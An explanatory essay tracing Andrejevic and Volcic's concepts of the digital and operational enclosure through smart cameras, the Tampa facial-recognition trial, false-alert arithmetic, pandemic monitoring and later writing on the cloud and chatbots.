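# Mark Andrejevic and Zala Volcic on smart cameras and the operational enclosure

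## The ideas behind the argument, 2007 to 2019

Mark Andrejevic and Zala Volcic are media scholars at Monash University in Australia. In 2021 they published "'Smart' Cameras and the Operational Enclosure", an article about networked cameras whose software recognises faces, objects or behaviour and can trigger a response, such as an alert to a guard. Andrejevic had already used the word "enclosure" in a 2007 essay about wireless networks and "operational" in a 2019 paper about automated surveillance, both of which he wrote alone.

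Monash University lists Andrejevic as a professor in its School of Media, Film and Journalism, with interests in surveillance, data mining and popular culture. Andrejevic published *Reality TV: The Work of Being Watched* in 2004 and *iSpy*, on surveillance in interactive media, in 2007. Volcic, an associate professor at Monash, works on media, nationalism and identity. She lived through the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s and studied their propaganda. She attributes her approach to teaching largely to that experience, according to Monash University's *Monash academic honoured with top national teaching award* (2024).

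The two wrote about nationalism before they wrote about cameras. In *Nation Branding in the Era of Commercial Nationalism*, Volcic and Andrejevic (2011) studied Slovenia's attempts to market itself, drawing partly on twelve interviews with the consultants and officials involved. They argued that a government which brands its country also asks its citizens to "live" the brand and spread it for free, so that marketing becomes a way of governing. In *Commercial Nationalism*, Volcic and Andrejevic (2016) defined the term as both companies' use of nationalism to sell or to win ratings and states' use of commercial techniques to promote national agendas. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation is their example of the first, and a US Department of Homeland Security tie-in with a Disney film is one of the second. Little of this concerns surveillance, but in the 2011 article they already borrow from the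 French philosopher Michel Foucault the idea that a state can steer a population without its members noticing, which Andrejevic returned to in 2019.

### San Francisco and the digital enclosure

In the English enclosures, landowners fenced off common fields, and villagers who had lived from those fields had to return as hired hands on the owners' terms. Andrejevic's *Surveillance in the Digital Enclosure* (2007) applies the comparison to networks. A digital enclosure is an interactive space whose owner records and controls the data its users generate. Users must accept the recording to enter, and Andrejevic puts "freely" in quotation marks when describing this choice because the alternative is to go without access.

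His main example was a plan to cover San Francisco with free wireless internet, using a network that the internet provider EarthLink would build and run. The San Francisco Budget Analyst estimated in *Fiscal Feasibility Analysis of a Citywide Wireless Broadband Network* (2007) that the network would need 1,500 to 1,900 transmitters, most of them on light poles, across the city's 47 square miles. EarthLink would sell a fast service for about $22 a month, and Google would be the only provider of a slower, free one. The city would pay nothing. In its fact sheet *San Francisco's Wireless Broadband Internet Access (WiFi) Network*, it expected $600,000 in guaranteed payments and 5% of access revenue, and stressed that about 30% of residents had no computer or internet access at home.

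Advertising would pay for the free service. In the version of his essay that opens *The New Media of Surveillance*, a collection by Shoshana Magnet and Kelly Gates, Andrejevic writes that Google hoped to choose advertisements by where the user was standing. Someone in Union Square might see one for Macy's, and someone near Fisherman's Wharf might see one for a seafood restaurant. To do that, Google would need a record of people's movements through the day, and it could combine that record with their searches, email and map requests. EPIC (2006), a privacy group writing jointly with two civil liberties organisations, added that users would have to give an email address and log in every time, so Google could follow one person from session to session, and that nobody could opt out of the targeting.

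Supporters and critics of the plan disagreed about how much users would have given up. SPUR (2007), an urban policy group that backed the plan, said that any user could switch location tracking off. ACLU of Northern California and EFF (2007), the two organisations that had written with EPIC, found that under the contract only EarthLink's paying customers had this option. Those customers also had a 60-day limit on stored location data. The two groups found no limits on tracking the location of people using Google's free service, logging what they looked at, or how long Google kept the data. The only restraint was a promise that signing in would require "minimal" information, a term the contract did not define. The city's fact sheet supports their finding on location, since it lists the opt-out for EarthLink's subscribers but not for Google's users. People who could not afford the monthly fee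 would have given Google a record of where they had been in exchange for access, which is a very clear example of Andrejevic's concept.

Andrejevic said he did not object to the technology itself. Engineers can build networks that keep no detailed records, and for him the question was who owns the network and sets the terms of access. In the San Francisco documents, SPUR pointed out that civil liberties advocates in other cities had objected to publicly owned networks because they give the government direct access to user data. The ACLU and EFF cited Portland as an example, where the agreement barred outside providers from collecting more personal information than the service needed. A private owner under a strict contract may well record less than a public owner under a loose one, so the terms seem to matter at least as much as ownership. In *Privacy, Exploitation, and the Digital Enclosure*,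 Andrejevic (2009) put more emphasis on the terms. He compared generating personal data to productive labour, and asked regulators to look at the power relations behind the terms of access as well as at privacy and consumer choice.

Nobody ever used the San Francisco network. EarthLink withdrew its offer in August 2007, and RCR Wireless News' *SF kills Wi-Fi plans* (2007) reported the formal end in September, when a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors declined to vote on the contract. EarthLink withdrew for financial reasons. Its chief executive, Rolla Huff, called a model in which the company carried all the upfront risk "simply unworkable". The case is therefore evidence of what two companies proposed and the city's negotiators accepted, but not of what Google would have done with the data.

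Andrejevic's other example did happen, on a much smaller scale. A friend of his bought a DVD in the United States and took it to Australia, along with an American laptop to play it on. The high-definition version would not start until he registered online. When he did, the system detected which country he was in and blocked the film. The enclosure here not only records a customer but also identifies his situation and acts on it, with no person making the decision at that moment. This is already most of what Andrejevic would describe twelve years later.

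### The panopticon

The 2019 paper starts from the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that a superintendent in a central tower could see into every cell while the prisoners could not see him. A prisoner never knows whether anyone is watching, so the safe course is to behave as if someone always is. Foucault made this the model of what he called discipline, in which people take over the work of controlling themselves.

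Andrejevic's reading emphasizes the tower. The inspector is hidden, but the tower fills the prisoners' view and reminds them all day that he may be there. Once they have absorbed this, he hardly needs to be there. Bentham wanted to secure obedience with as few overseers, as little punishment and as little actual watching as possible.

### How automated surveillance differs

In *To Preempt a Thief*, Andrejevic (2017) had already contrasted the panopticon with predictive policing, a newer practice in which police use data mining to forecast crimes and act before they occur. He distinguished panoptic surveillance, which depends on the public knowing about it, from what he called environmental surveillance. His *Automating Surveillance* (2019) extends the contrast to automated monitoring in general, by companies as well as states.

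The argument begins with the amount of data that sensors in phones, speakers, cameras and streets collect without anyone choosing to look. It is more than people could ever read, so software has to sort it, and that software can also respond to the data, as it increasingly does. Andrejevic calls this a cascading logic of automation. Collection makes automated processing almost unavoidable, because no city could hire enough people to watch everything its sensors pick up. Automated response follows less strictly, since a system could sort a million faces and still leave every decision to a human being. The paper explains this second step, as far as it does, by the aim of pre-emption, which means acting on a predicted event before it happens. An operator with that aim has to detect the event in time, and waiting for a person to think it over causes delay.

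Deterrence gives a person who might commit an act a reason not to. Partial surveillance is enough for this, provided people know about it and internalise it. Pre-emption stops the act from outside, without trying to change the person's reasons. It requires comprehensive surveillance, because nobody can prevent an event that no sensor detects, but the people being watched need not know about it. Foucault had written that constantly observing a prisoner is both too much and too little. It is too much because the prisoner doesn't actually need to be observed, and too little because what matters is that he knows he may be. Andrejevic reverses this for automated systems, arguing that the panopticon is too much because the target need not know anything, and too little because it covers only part of what happens.

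Deterrence takes few resources, and Andrejevic draws on Elayne Rapping's writing about the American television series *Cops* to explain why anyone would give it up. Rapping found that the show portrays the criminal as a kind of terrorist, irrational and out of reach, who is unaffected by the knowledge of being watched. This describes well how people who sell or order such systems may imagine their targets, but it is less accurate about the people in front of the cameras, most of whom can notice a camera and behave accordingly. Andrejevic also attributes the desire for total monitoring to a wish to stop depending on trust in strangers, a theme of his later work with Volcic.

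He then names three features of automated surveillance. Operationalism is the first, and his short formula for it is that such a system "acts instead of displays or warns". An algorithm forecasts a crime and sends police to catch the offender in the act. (Media theorists also speak of operational images, made for a machine to act on and not for a person to look at.)

The next idea is environmental governance, which steers people by changing their surroundings rather than their minds. The paper uses the term environmentality, which Andrejevic takes from Foucault's late lectures by way of Jennifer Gabrys, a scholar of smart cities. The surroundings serve as both sensor and instrument. A modest example is a billboard that changes its display in real time based on what sensors detect about the people nearby. The operator varies what passers-by see, measures what they do, and varies it again,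 without instructing them or trying to improve their character.

Framelessness, finally, is the absence of any limit set in advance on what is recorded, where, or for what purpose. It follows from data mining, because analysts hope to find unexpected correlations and so cannot say beforehand which data are irrelevant. Andrejevic expects interactive devices to gain new sensors indefinitely, including sensors for biometrics and mood. Older forms of monitoring were more confined. In factories, for example, employers watched workers only on site, which helped to separate work from home. People carry networked devices between the two and can be monitored in both.

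None of this requires the systems to work well. Andrejevic calls total capture impossible but worries that institutions will act as if they could achieve it. He says that when a prediction fails, operators blame missing or faulty data and ask for more. This makes the theory hard to test, because both a system's successes and its failures can count as support for it. It does make one testable prediction, that operators respond to errors by collecting more data. An operator who responded to repeated mistakes by recording less, or by switching the system off, would be a counterexample. The paper relies on press reports and the work of other theorists, and contains no original measurements.

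### Cameras that still deter

An obvious objection is that cameras still work in the old way, by making people feel watched. A shopkeeper who shows customers themselves on a screen by the entrance is applying Bentham's idea. Dummy cameras still sell, and like the panopticon's tower, they can deter people even when nobody is watching. Even Andrejevic's example of police sent out by an algorithm is less clear than it looks, since a patrol car on a street corner is also a warning to everyone who sees it.

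Andrejevic replies early in the paper that the new forms emerge alongside what came before and displace it only in some contexts. He still gives the symbolic side of surveillance a role, which is to persuade the public to submit to comprehensive data collection for the sake of security and convenience. Some readers have made the break sharper than he did. Real Life's *Outside the tower* (2019), a short commentary on the paper, described the aims of the two kinds of surveillance as "entirely different, even antithetical".

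The reply meets the objection, but if both kinds coexist, the paper no longer supports the claim that an age of discipline gives way to an age of pre-emption. Words like "post-disciplinary", which Andrejevic uses, then overstate what he shows. The paper still supports a claim about function, which can be tested simply by asking whether a system would work as well if nobody knew it was there. A dummy camera would be useless, but software that compares passing faces with a watchlist, a stored set of faces to look for, would work just as well, and perhaps better.

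That "perhaps better" gives some support to the commentary's word "antithetical." Andrejevic says that automated systems are meant to capture undisciplined activity, meaning what people do when they are not adjusting to a watcher, because this makes prediction accurate. A camera that deters people changes what they do and so spoils that record. An advertiser who studies shoppers' habits would therefore have a reason to keep the sensors inconspicuous, but a shopkeeper worried about theft has no such reason and can put up a large sign while also running face-matching software.

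## How smart cameras turn a space into an enclosure, 2021

A shop is also the basic example in Andrejevic and Volcic's account of the operational enclosure. When a camera recognises someone on the watchlist, the system calls security and locks the doors. *Privacy’s Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, reports this example and summarises their concept as automated identification, sorting, decision-making and response, which together let someone govern a space. This account of the 2021 article relies on other scholars' reports of it, chiefly that chapter, and on Andrejevic and Volcic's other papers.

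As a working definition, an operational enclosure is a space whose sensors identify and sort the people in it and trigger actions on them. In the digital enclosures Andrejevic described in 2007, people had to log in or register, but here a shopper only has to walk in with their face visible to the camera. The system can also respond physically, by keeping a person inside a building.

### One camera at an entrance

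The idea of the operational image comes from the German filmmaker Harun Farocki. In an interview quoted in the Harun Farocki Institut's *Which Operativity?*, he said he meant "images that aren't there to report anything". The screen at that moment showed footage from a traffic camera used to control a set of traffic lights, with a square around each car. The squares help people follow what the software is doing, but the software doesn't need them.

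A camera at the entrance to an office building can do the same with faces. It records a frame, which is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Software finds a face in the grid, crops it and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. The Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* lists the distance between the eyes and the outline of the jaw among the features such software measures. In many newer systems, a neural network determines the features, and nobody can easily say what each number in the template represents.

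The software then compares the template with every template on the watchlist and scores each pair for similarity. If the best score is 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the operator has set a threshold of 0.80, the system counts this as a match, and the turnstile stays shut or a guard's phone buzzes. With a threshold of 0.85, the same visitor would walk in, and nobody would know the score was close.

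Once the software has made the template, the picture is no longer something that a person looks at, and every later step uses only the numbers. The handbook chapter quotes Andrejevic and Volcic: "for the purposes of recognition and response no image need be produced". Taken literally, that is too strong, because the software needs the camera's grid of numbers to start from, but nobody has to see the picture or keep it. In *Seeing Like a Border*, a companion paper to the article on smart cameras, Andrejevic and Volcic (2021) describe the change as a collapse. An ordinary portrait is iconic, meaning that it works by looking like someone. The automated system collapses this likeness into the image's operational role, leaving only a score at the building entrance.

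They also consider what traces of the visual survive. One obvious trace is the alert, if it shows the guard two photographs to compare. But a system need not show people the faces it compares. *Privacy’s Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* reports that an Australian convenience-store chain blurred customers' faces for its own staff while its software went on comparing them.

European data protection law draws a line at about the same step, treating a photograph as biometric data only after "specific technical processing". The chapter rejects this separation because anyone with the right software can extract a template from any clear photograph of a face. Clearview AI, a company that collects about 1.5 billion online images a month, does this to every face it finds. On this view, a photograph is a biometric sample from the moment someone takes it. The disagreement matters much more for a holiday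 photograph that has been online for ten years than for a camera at a door, where the template follows in a fraction of a second.

### From borders to enclosures

*Seeing Like a Border* takes its title from Chris Rumford, a British sociologist who in 2011 asked what it might mean to "see like a border". The phrase plays on James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book about how governments view their territory from the centre. Rumford argued that much bordering happens away from the frontier, and that businesses and ordinary citizens do some of it. Someone looking outward from the capital will miss these borders, as will people who are never stopped by them.

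Andrejevic and Volcic extend this to automated vision, which they say allows borders to expand into enclosures and the enclosures to multiply. This is partly because facial recognition makes each additional check take very little effort. At a conventional border, officers check people as they cross a line. To check them anywhere else, an official has to stop them and ask for papers, which takes time and makes them aware of the check. With facial recognition, the owner of a station or an office can check people at every door and again inside, until the checking is continuous throughout the area. Each owner can also keep a separate watchlist, so new enclosures can appear without any state moving its border.

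Borders already treat some travellers differently from others. Erwin (2015), in *Living by Algorithm*, describes immigration kiosks that let most people through quickly but alert an officer to someone who has recently visited a flagged country or who happens to share a name with a serial killer. Andrejevic and Volcic draw on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze to explain how a whole space could work like this. In an essay on what he called societies of control, Deleuze argued that closed institutions such as the prison, the school and the factory were giving way to continuous control in the open, where a code grants or refuses access. He used an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents carry an electronic card that raises the barriers to their street and their building, but may fail on a given day or between certain hours. Deleuze called a person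 in such a system a "dividual", because the system deals with pieces of data about someone rather than the whole individual.

*Seeing Like a Border* describes something close to this, with a face in place of the card. Physical space becomes "deformable" for each individual, so the same door can open for one visitor and stay shut for the next. The word "enclosure" is a little awkward here, because Deleuze used it for the old walled institutions that control replaced. Readers who come to the paper from Deleuze will probably find the vocabulary reversed. The two uses are compatible, though, because Andrejevic's enclosures need only an owner who sets the terms, with or without walls.

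Andrejevic and Volcic take the concept of biopower from Foucault, who used the term for power exercised over the life, health and movement of populations. Biopower usually works on averages. A city that widens its streets to improve the air and speed up trade changes the surroundings of everyone who lives there, and its officials judge the result by death rates and traffic, without watching any particular resident. Andrejevic and Volcic propose a "granular" form of biopower, which adjusts the surroundings person by person. It applies the environmental governance described in the 2019 paper at the scale of the individual.

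This kind of control requires surroundings that can change for one person and stay the same for the next, which is why the paper ends up discussing augmented and virtual reality. A headset can show every wearer a different street, whereas a building can only make smaller changes, such as opening a gate or changing a screen. According to Andrejevic and Volcic, the people who want to build and own augmented and virtual environments are anticipating this control.

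The shop with the locking doors is a poor example of granular control, because doors that lock when the camera recognises a suspected thief lock for every other customer too. Treating people separately in a physical space requires something like a turnstile, which admits one person at a time, and most shops and streets have nothing like that. Messaging a guard is more precise, but then a person carries out the response.

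### Nine correct alerts and ten false ones

All of this assumes that the camera recognises the right people. Suppose 10,000 people visit the office building in a day and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 90% of those 10 and falsely matches 0.1% of the other 9,990, it will raise 9 correct alerts, miss one listed person, and raise about 10 false alerts. It classifies about 99.9% of visitors correctly, but more than half of the people it flags are not on the list.

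This happens because so few of the visitors are on the list. If only one listed person came that day, the same system would still raise about 10 false alerts and at most one correct one. The operator can raise the threshold. If that lowers detection to 80% and false matches to 0.01%, the system raises 8 correct alerts and about one false one, but it misses two listed people instead of one. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many innocent visitors to stop for each listed person caught, and the visitors cannot find out what was decided.

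A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each visitor with every face on the list and each comparison carries a chance of a false match. If that chance is one in a million, a list of 1,000 faces gives each visitor about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, which is the 0.1% in the example. A list of 10,000 faces gives about 1%, or 100 false alerts a day. If operators keep adding faces just in case, as Andrejevic's idea of framelessness would lead one to expect, the alerts become less reliable unless the operators also raise the threshold.

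The example also wrongly assumes that false matches are spread evenly among visitors. Erwin writes that smart cameras regularly raised alerts on people with particular physical characteristics, such as being older and dark-skinned, and that lighting and crowds made the errors worse. He relies partly on research from 2004, and the software has improved a great deal since. But even with very good software, a visitor who closely resembles someone on the list may well set off the alert every morning on the way to work.

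### The Tampa trial

Gates (2010), in *The Tampa “Smart CCTV” Experiment*, describes how Visionics added its facial recognition software, free of charge, to 36 police cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district of Tampa, Florida, in June 2001. The software searched the video for faces and compared them with a database of wanted people. Gates uses Andrejevic's earlier term for the plan, which was to make the district "a sort of 'digital enclosure'" that middle-class consumers would find safe. The police dropped the software in August 2003, after a two-year trial, because it had not identified a single wanted person.

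That result could mean that the software missed wanted people as they walked past, or that few of them spent their evenings in Ybor City. Gates argues that the failure was not purely technical. The installation set off a public quarrel in the streets, in the press and at city hall, partly over whether the police should have such a power at all.

Tampa looks like a serious counterexample to Andrejevic's 2019 theory, since the operator responded to failure by switching a system off rather than collecting more data. But Gates also reports a wider pattern that fits the theory better. Ordinary surveillance cameras had disappointed the police forces that bought them, partly because of the limits of the people watching the screens, and their operators tried to improve them with computers rather than take them down. The Tampa trial was one of these attempts. So although it contradicts the theory's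 prediction about a single system, it illustrates fairly well how one disappointing technology leads to the next.

The software was also meant to deter criminals and reassure the public. The London borough of Newham had tried the same company's software in 1998, on a network of 140 fixed cameras and 11 mobile units. Its security chief, Robert Lack, said the aim was to reduce the public's fear of crime and make criminals think they were more likely to be detected. Gates concludes that whether the system worked mattered less than whether people believed it did. A Tampa detective similarly said that the cameras would "send a message". Software that never recognises anyone can serve that purpose, just as a dummy camera can.

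### Does the argument need accurate cameras?

Erwin agrees with Deleuze that smart surveillance sorts people and does not try to discipline them. But he thinks Deleuze and those who follow him have not fully weighed how prone to error the systems are. He says they overlook technology "doing the right operations to the wrong things". A system can detect, compare and respond exactly as designed and still mistake the person at the turnstile for somebody else.

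Andrejevic and Volcic take a good deal from Deleuze, so the objection applies to some of their argument, but not to their claim that the owner of a space gains power over the people in it. False matches do not weaken that claim, because a door that locks on the wrong person still stops them. The claim holds as long as somebody or something acts on the system's output. Tampa does not meet even that condition, because the system never produced a correct match for the police to act on.

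Misidentification is a bigger problem for the claim about granular biopower. The claim is that a space can treat each person differently, and the interesting version is that it treats people according to who they are. In the worked example, the building would mistake about 10 of the 19 people it flags for somebody else. Its control would still be granular because it singles out individuals, but it would often single out the wrong ones. Pre-emption also depends on identifying people accurately.

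Errors also change how people respond to alerts. A guard who finds that every second alert is wrong may start to ignore them, or may look hard at both photographs before acting. In the research that Erwin draws on, a smart camera system consists of a camera, software and a human operator who starts any action, so an alert is only a suggestion. With Andrejevic and Volcic's locking doors, there is no operator, and the same error rate does much more damage. How far a space is an operational enclosure therefore seems to depend more on how much of the response its owner has automated than on how accurate its cameras are.

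In the later *Facial Recognition in Everyday Life*, Andrejevic, O'Malley and colleagues (2027) also note that much of the criticism of facial recognition has concentrated on bias and accuracy, and they focus instead on what the technology does to anonymity in shared and public space. There is good reason for this, since a critic who objects only to errors has less to say as the software improves. Still, the Tampa police gave the lack of results as their reason for stopping, not a concern for anonymity.

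### Identity and resemblance

In *The Ontological Shift in Surveillance*, Eneman, Ljungberg and colleagues (2025) start from the similarity score itself. They return to the "surveillant assemblage", a term Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson introduced in 2000 to describe how separate systems each record part of a person's life. Records held by a pharmacy, a bank and the tax office, for example, together form a "data double" that stands in for the person. Eneman and colleagues argue that live facial recognition in policing no longer fits this description. The new systems approximate people, rather than representing them as the older ones did, by estimating how probable a resemblance is. They also merge recognition, suspicion and intervention into a single automated inference.

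*Seeing Like a Border* also describes representation giving way to something else and a collapse of steps that used to be separate. But an operational enclosure identifies the people in it, whereas the system Eneman and colleagues describe assesses resemblance, not identity. Their description is closer to what the camera at the office entrance does. It had a score of 0.83 and a threshold of 0.80, but it never established who the visitor was. The error in the worked example comes from treating the score as the visitor's identity.

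It is less clear whether this amounts to an "ontological" shift. A guard with a photograph pinned to the wall also identifies people by resemblance, as did the software used in Tampa in 2001. Facial recognition adds a cut-off that someone sets in advance and the system applies to everyone who walks past. Recognition and intervention merge completely only where no officer checks the alert before the stop.

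The two terms also raise different questions about responsibility. An enclosure has an owner who chooses the watchlist, the threshold and the response, while an assemblage has no owner because it grows as institutions connect their records. Enclosure may therefore be the more useful idea for Eneman and colleagues' concern about democratic accountability, since a court or a regulator can question the owner. *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* recounts a 2020 case in which an English court examined South Wales Police's use of facial recognition at large public events. The court accepted that the practice was proportionate but found that it violated the right to private life, because the rules left the police too free to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras.

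## Pandemic monitoring and later joint work, 2021 to 2025

During the COVID-19 pandemic, those who controlled entry to a place might want a visitor's temperature, test result and list of recent contacts as well as a name. In *Pandemic Lessons*, Andrejevic and Volcic (2021) describe the tools that companies offered for collecting this information, and argue that the pandemic helped to extend internet-style tracking into physical space. The paper came out in October 2021, the same year as their article on smart cameras.

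Andrejevic and Volcic compare the pandemic with the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when the US Defense Department's research agency planned a "database of databases" called Total Information Awareness. It would search card purchases, car rentals and flights for signs of terrorism, and recognise people from a distance by their bodies. The programme closed after bad publicity, but intelligence agencies went on collecting data in much the same way. Governments also asked the public to report anything suspicious. In 2005 a former Australian intelligence official advised people to look out for somebody who seemed concerned and anxious. They point out that this description also fits a person following the advice.

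A terrorist is a particular person with a plan, but anyone could carry the virus without knowing it and spread it through ordinary contact, so a system meant to stop it would have to follow everybody.

### Work, movement and bodies

The paper covers three kinds of monitoring, starting with remote supervision of work and study. A few months into the pandemic, thousands of companies were recording their employees' web browsing and active hours, according to a Washington Post report that Andrejevic and Volcic cite. One product kept a minute-by-minute record of every app and website, labelled each as productive or unproductive, and ranked workers by score. It also reportedly alerted managers to signs that someone was looking for another job. The exam software Proctorio flagged students for unusual head or eye movements, or for finishing too quickly or too slowly. For a while, Zoom notified meeting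 hosts when a participant had clicked away for more than 30 seconds. Much of this went beyond normal office supervision, so Andrejevic and Volcic suspect that employers used remote work as an excuse for something they already wanted. In warehouses and factories, some employers logged which workers had been near each other, and they could use the same log to identify who was organising a union.

Governments tracked people's movements mostly through their phones. Contact-tracing apps recorded who had been close to whom. Some also stored locations, and others checked whether people had left their place of quarantine. Phones had kept records like these for years, but governments now used them directly to manage public health. Cafés and restaurants also put phone scanning to commercial use. A customer scanned one QR code to register the visit for the health authorities and another to see the menu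 and order. The second code let the café employ fewer waiters and keep a history of what each customer bought. Andrejevic and Volcic call this the digital enclosure of an exchange that used to leave no trace.

Identifying bodies at a distance is the topic closest to their work on smart cameras. The lift makers Otis, Schindler and Hyundai developed systems that recognise a person's face, look up their floor and assign a lift, so that nobody has to touch a button. Other systems combined facial recognition with infrared sensors to pick out someone with a raised temperature in a crowd. TensorMark put facial recognition into augmented reality glasses to let the wearer check another person's recent test results. The Russian company NtechLab supplied Moscow with its FindFace system for contact tracing and quarantine enforcement. If someone tested positive, the city could search its camera footage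 for the people they had met and track them down.

The evidence for these examples varies a good deal. Newspapers reported on employee software that companies were already using, but the information about the glasses comes from a press release, and the only source Andrejevic and Volcic list for FindFace is NtechLab's own product page. That page can show what NtechLab was selling, but it is poor evidence of how many contacts Moscow found.

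### A border that each person carries

Foucault described how towns once dealt with plague by keeping everyone in place. He argued that later governments tried to remove the dangers of movement without stopping it, because their economies had come to depend on the movement of people and goods. The lockdowns of 2020 therefore looked outdated to Andrejevic and Volcic, and companies offered sensors as a way out of them.

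A general quarantine encloses everyone because nobody knows who is infected. If 1,000 people work in an office building, all of them stay at home. With cameras and a health database at the entrance, the owner might turn away only the 12 who have a high temperature or a recent contact with the virus. The quarantine border then surrounds each of those 12 people and moves with them. As Andrejevic and Volcic put it, "We carry our borders around with us." Every door with a sensor repeats the check, so someone admitted at nine o'clock can lose access at eleven because a colleague has tested positive. *Seeing Like a Border* describes the same spread of checks through a space, and the pandemic added a health status that could change by the hour.

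This only works if the sensors can detect infection. Even a perfect temperature camera will miss an infected person who has no fever, and Andrejevic and Volcic mention the delay before symptoms appear. One attempt to get around that delay was the Oura ring, a $500 sleep tracker that the US National Basketball Association promoted to limit the spread of the virus among its players. Research suggested that the ring could help to detect an infection up to three days before symptoms. But players have to agree to wear it, so it lacks the main attraction of a camera, which is that it works without people's cooperation.

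### Surveillance in place of trust

Discipline depends on some trust, because the authority expects people to follow rules they have absorbed. Environmental governance doesn't need that trust, since an official who can track a quarantined man's phone in real time doesn't have to trust him to stay at home. Andrejevic and Volcic think this is a large part of the appeal of monitoring, and that the appeal is based on a mistake.

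People constantly rely on strangers. Drivers trust each other to stop at red lights, and shoppers trust that nobody has tampered with the fruit. This always involves some risk, and Andrejevic and Volcic argue that no amount of monitoring could eliminate it. People depend on one another economically, biologically and through language, so they cannot withdraw from this dependence, and surveillance can never fully replace the trust that goes with it. Surveillance may also make things worse, because people who are all treated as possible suspects learn to distrust each other and then ask for more surveillance.

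Andrejevic and Volcic blame commercial media for some of this. Platforms that tailor everything to the individual encourage people to see information as a matter of personal preference and to overlook how much they depend on others. People who regard a mask or a vaccine as a purely private decision may not cooperate voluntarily, and comprehensive monitoring then seems like a way to make up for that.

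The argument shows that no amount of monitoring could make trust unnecessary everywhere, but monitoring could still replace trust in one particular place. Ticket barriers replaced trust in passengers to pay, more or less successfully, and most buyers of smart cameras want something equally limited. A stronger argument would be that monitoring requires trust in whoever runs it. Someone who distrusts the government is unlikely to install its contact-tracing app, however well the app works. Andrejevic and Volcic accept that tracking has a role in a pandemic, but only as an addition to collective action.

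### Which systems lasted

They also concede that it was unclear whether any of the biometric tools had helped much against the virus. Lockdowns and contact tracing by people were still the most common responses worldwide. The most widely used technologies did fairly simple things, such as checking whether people followed restrictions and notifying those who had visited places with an outbreak.

Andrejevic and Volcic nevertheless predicted that many of the systems would outlast the pandemic. A company that has paid for touchless doors is more likely to find another use for them than to remove them. It can use tracking installed for distancing to study how staff use the office or how productive they are, and fever scanners can be used again in the next flu season. Many of the products were also in development before 2020, and their makers still wanted to sell them.

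Confirming the forecast would require following particular installations and finding the same equipment still running after the health rules had ended. A shop that bought new facial recognition cameras in 2024 would not count, since it might have bought them anyway. The paper's own examples give only early hints. Zoom had already dropped its attention tracker. QR ordering looked more durable, because by July 2021, according to a New York Times report cited in the paper, restaurants were using it to build databases of their customers. A printed QR code costs almost nothing, so restaurants would keep the system for the wages it saves and the data it collects, not because of money already spent on it. If that is typical, the systems most likely to survive are those that keep earning money for their owners, whether or not they were expensive to install.

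### What vendors can tell a researcher

In *Granular biopolitics*, Andrejevic, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) draw on fieldwork at security industry trade shows. They found that the pandemic gave vendors another reason to promote kinds of individualized control they were already developing. "Frictionless" entry, for example, had meant easier passage through turnstiles and ticket gates, but it could now also mean a way to cope with the new checkpoints for symptoms and vaccination. "Granular" has the same sense in the title as in *Seeing Like a Border*.

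The paper opens with a New York lawyer who took her daughter to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall and was turned away after the venue's facial recognition system identified her. The venue's parent company, which also owns Madison Square Garden, reportedly kept a database of people employed by law firms that were suing it, and was systematically excluding them. This is a very clear example of an operational enclosure, with an owner, a watchlist and a refusal at the door, but it had nothing to do with health and doesn't show that pandemic equipment was put to a second use.

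Trade shows are a good place to learn what products are designed to do and what sellers think their customers want. A researcher who goes every year can also notice when vendors start advertising the same camera for a new purpose. But vendors are an unreliable source on how their products are actually used. They benefit from presenting a small pilot as a success, and have little reason to mention a customer who turned off the alerts because most were wrong. To find out how many buildings use a system, and whether guards act on it, a researcher would need contracts, audits or visits to the buildings. Newspaper reporters made the Radio City case public.

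Andrejevic, O'Neill and colleagues mostly allow for this by writing about the control that developers and operators "envisioned". But they also write that offices, apartment blocks and shopping malls "sprouted checkpoints" during the pandemic, which is a claim about use that sales presentations alone could not establish.

### The cloud and the chatbot

Andrejevic and Volcic's joint publications of 2025 are on other subjects. In *The cloud*, a chapter in a book on digital metaphors, Andrejevic and Volcic (2025) discuss why people call remote computing a "cloud". The word makes it sound weightless and hides the expensive, energy-hungry buildings where the computing happens. In their view, it also hides a political failure, because the public sector has left so much of this infrastructure to private companies. Some pioneers had imagined computing as a public utility, and the metaphor still benefits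 from their idealism. The word remains in use even though critics keep pointing out that the cloud is just other people's computers.

This is much the same question Andrejevic asked in 2007 about who owned the network in San Francisco. It also applies to smart cameras, since a shop may own the camera at its door but rent the server that compares the faces. The chapter discusses ownership but not identifying people or acting on them.

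Monash University also lists *Automated Parasociality: From Personalization to Personification*, published in May 2025 in the same journal as the article on smart cameras. A personalised system chooses a song or an advertisement for one user, while a personified one talks to that user as a character with a name and a manner. Both respond to the individual, like the door that opens for one visitor and stays shut for the next. But a camera can work on people who never notice it, whereas a chatbot needs their attention and usually their goodwill, so it is a less natural example of environmental governance.

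The word "parasocial" comes from a 1956 paper by Donald Horton and Richard Wohl about television viewers who feel they know a performer who has never heard of them. Researchers have since applied it to chatbots. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), for instance, connect parasociality with trust and warn that a chatbot's friendly tone can make unreliable information seem trustworthy.

Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that the term is wrong for any relation with a conversational machine. Horton and Wohl meant something one-sided and controlled by the performer. Talking back to the television doesn't change the programme, but a chatbot's next message depends on what the user has just written. For Banks, reciprocity requires only that each side's behaviour depend on the other's, not that the machine be conscious or the two sides equal. Banks does not discuss Andrejevic and Volcic, but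 the objection applies to their title if they use "parasociality" in Horton and Wohl's sense for machines that converse.

Banks also answers several likely objections. One is that a chatbot cannot refuse to respond. Banks answers that children cannot easily leave their parents either, and people still call that relation social. Some critics say that the user is taken in by a fiction, but Banks cites research in which people with chatbot companions know they are talking to a machine. Others say that users merely project feelings onto the chatbot. Banks replies that people also do this with their dogs, and nobody calls a dog owner's attachment parasocial.

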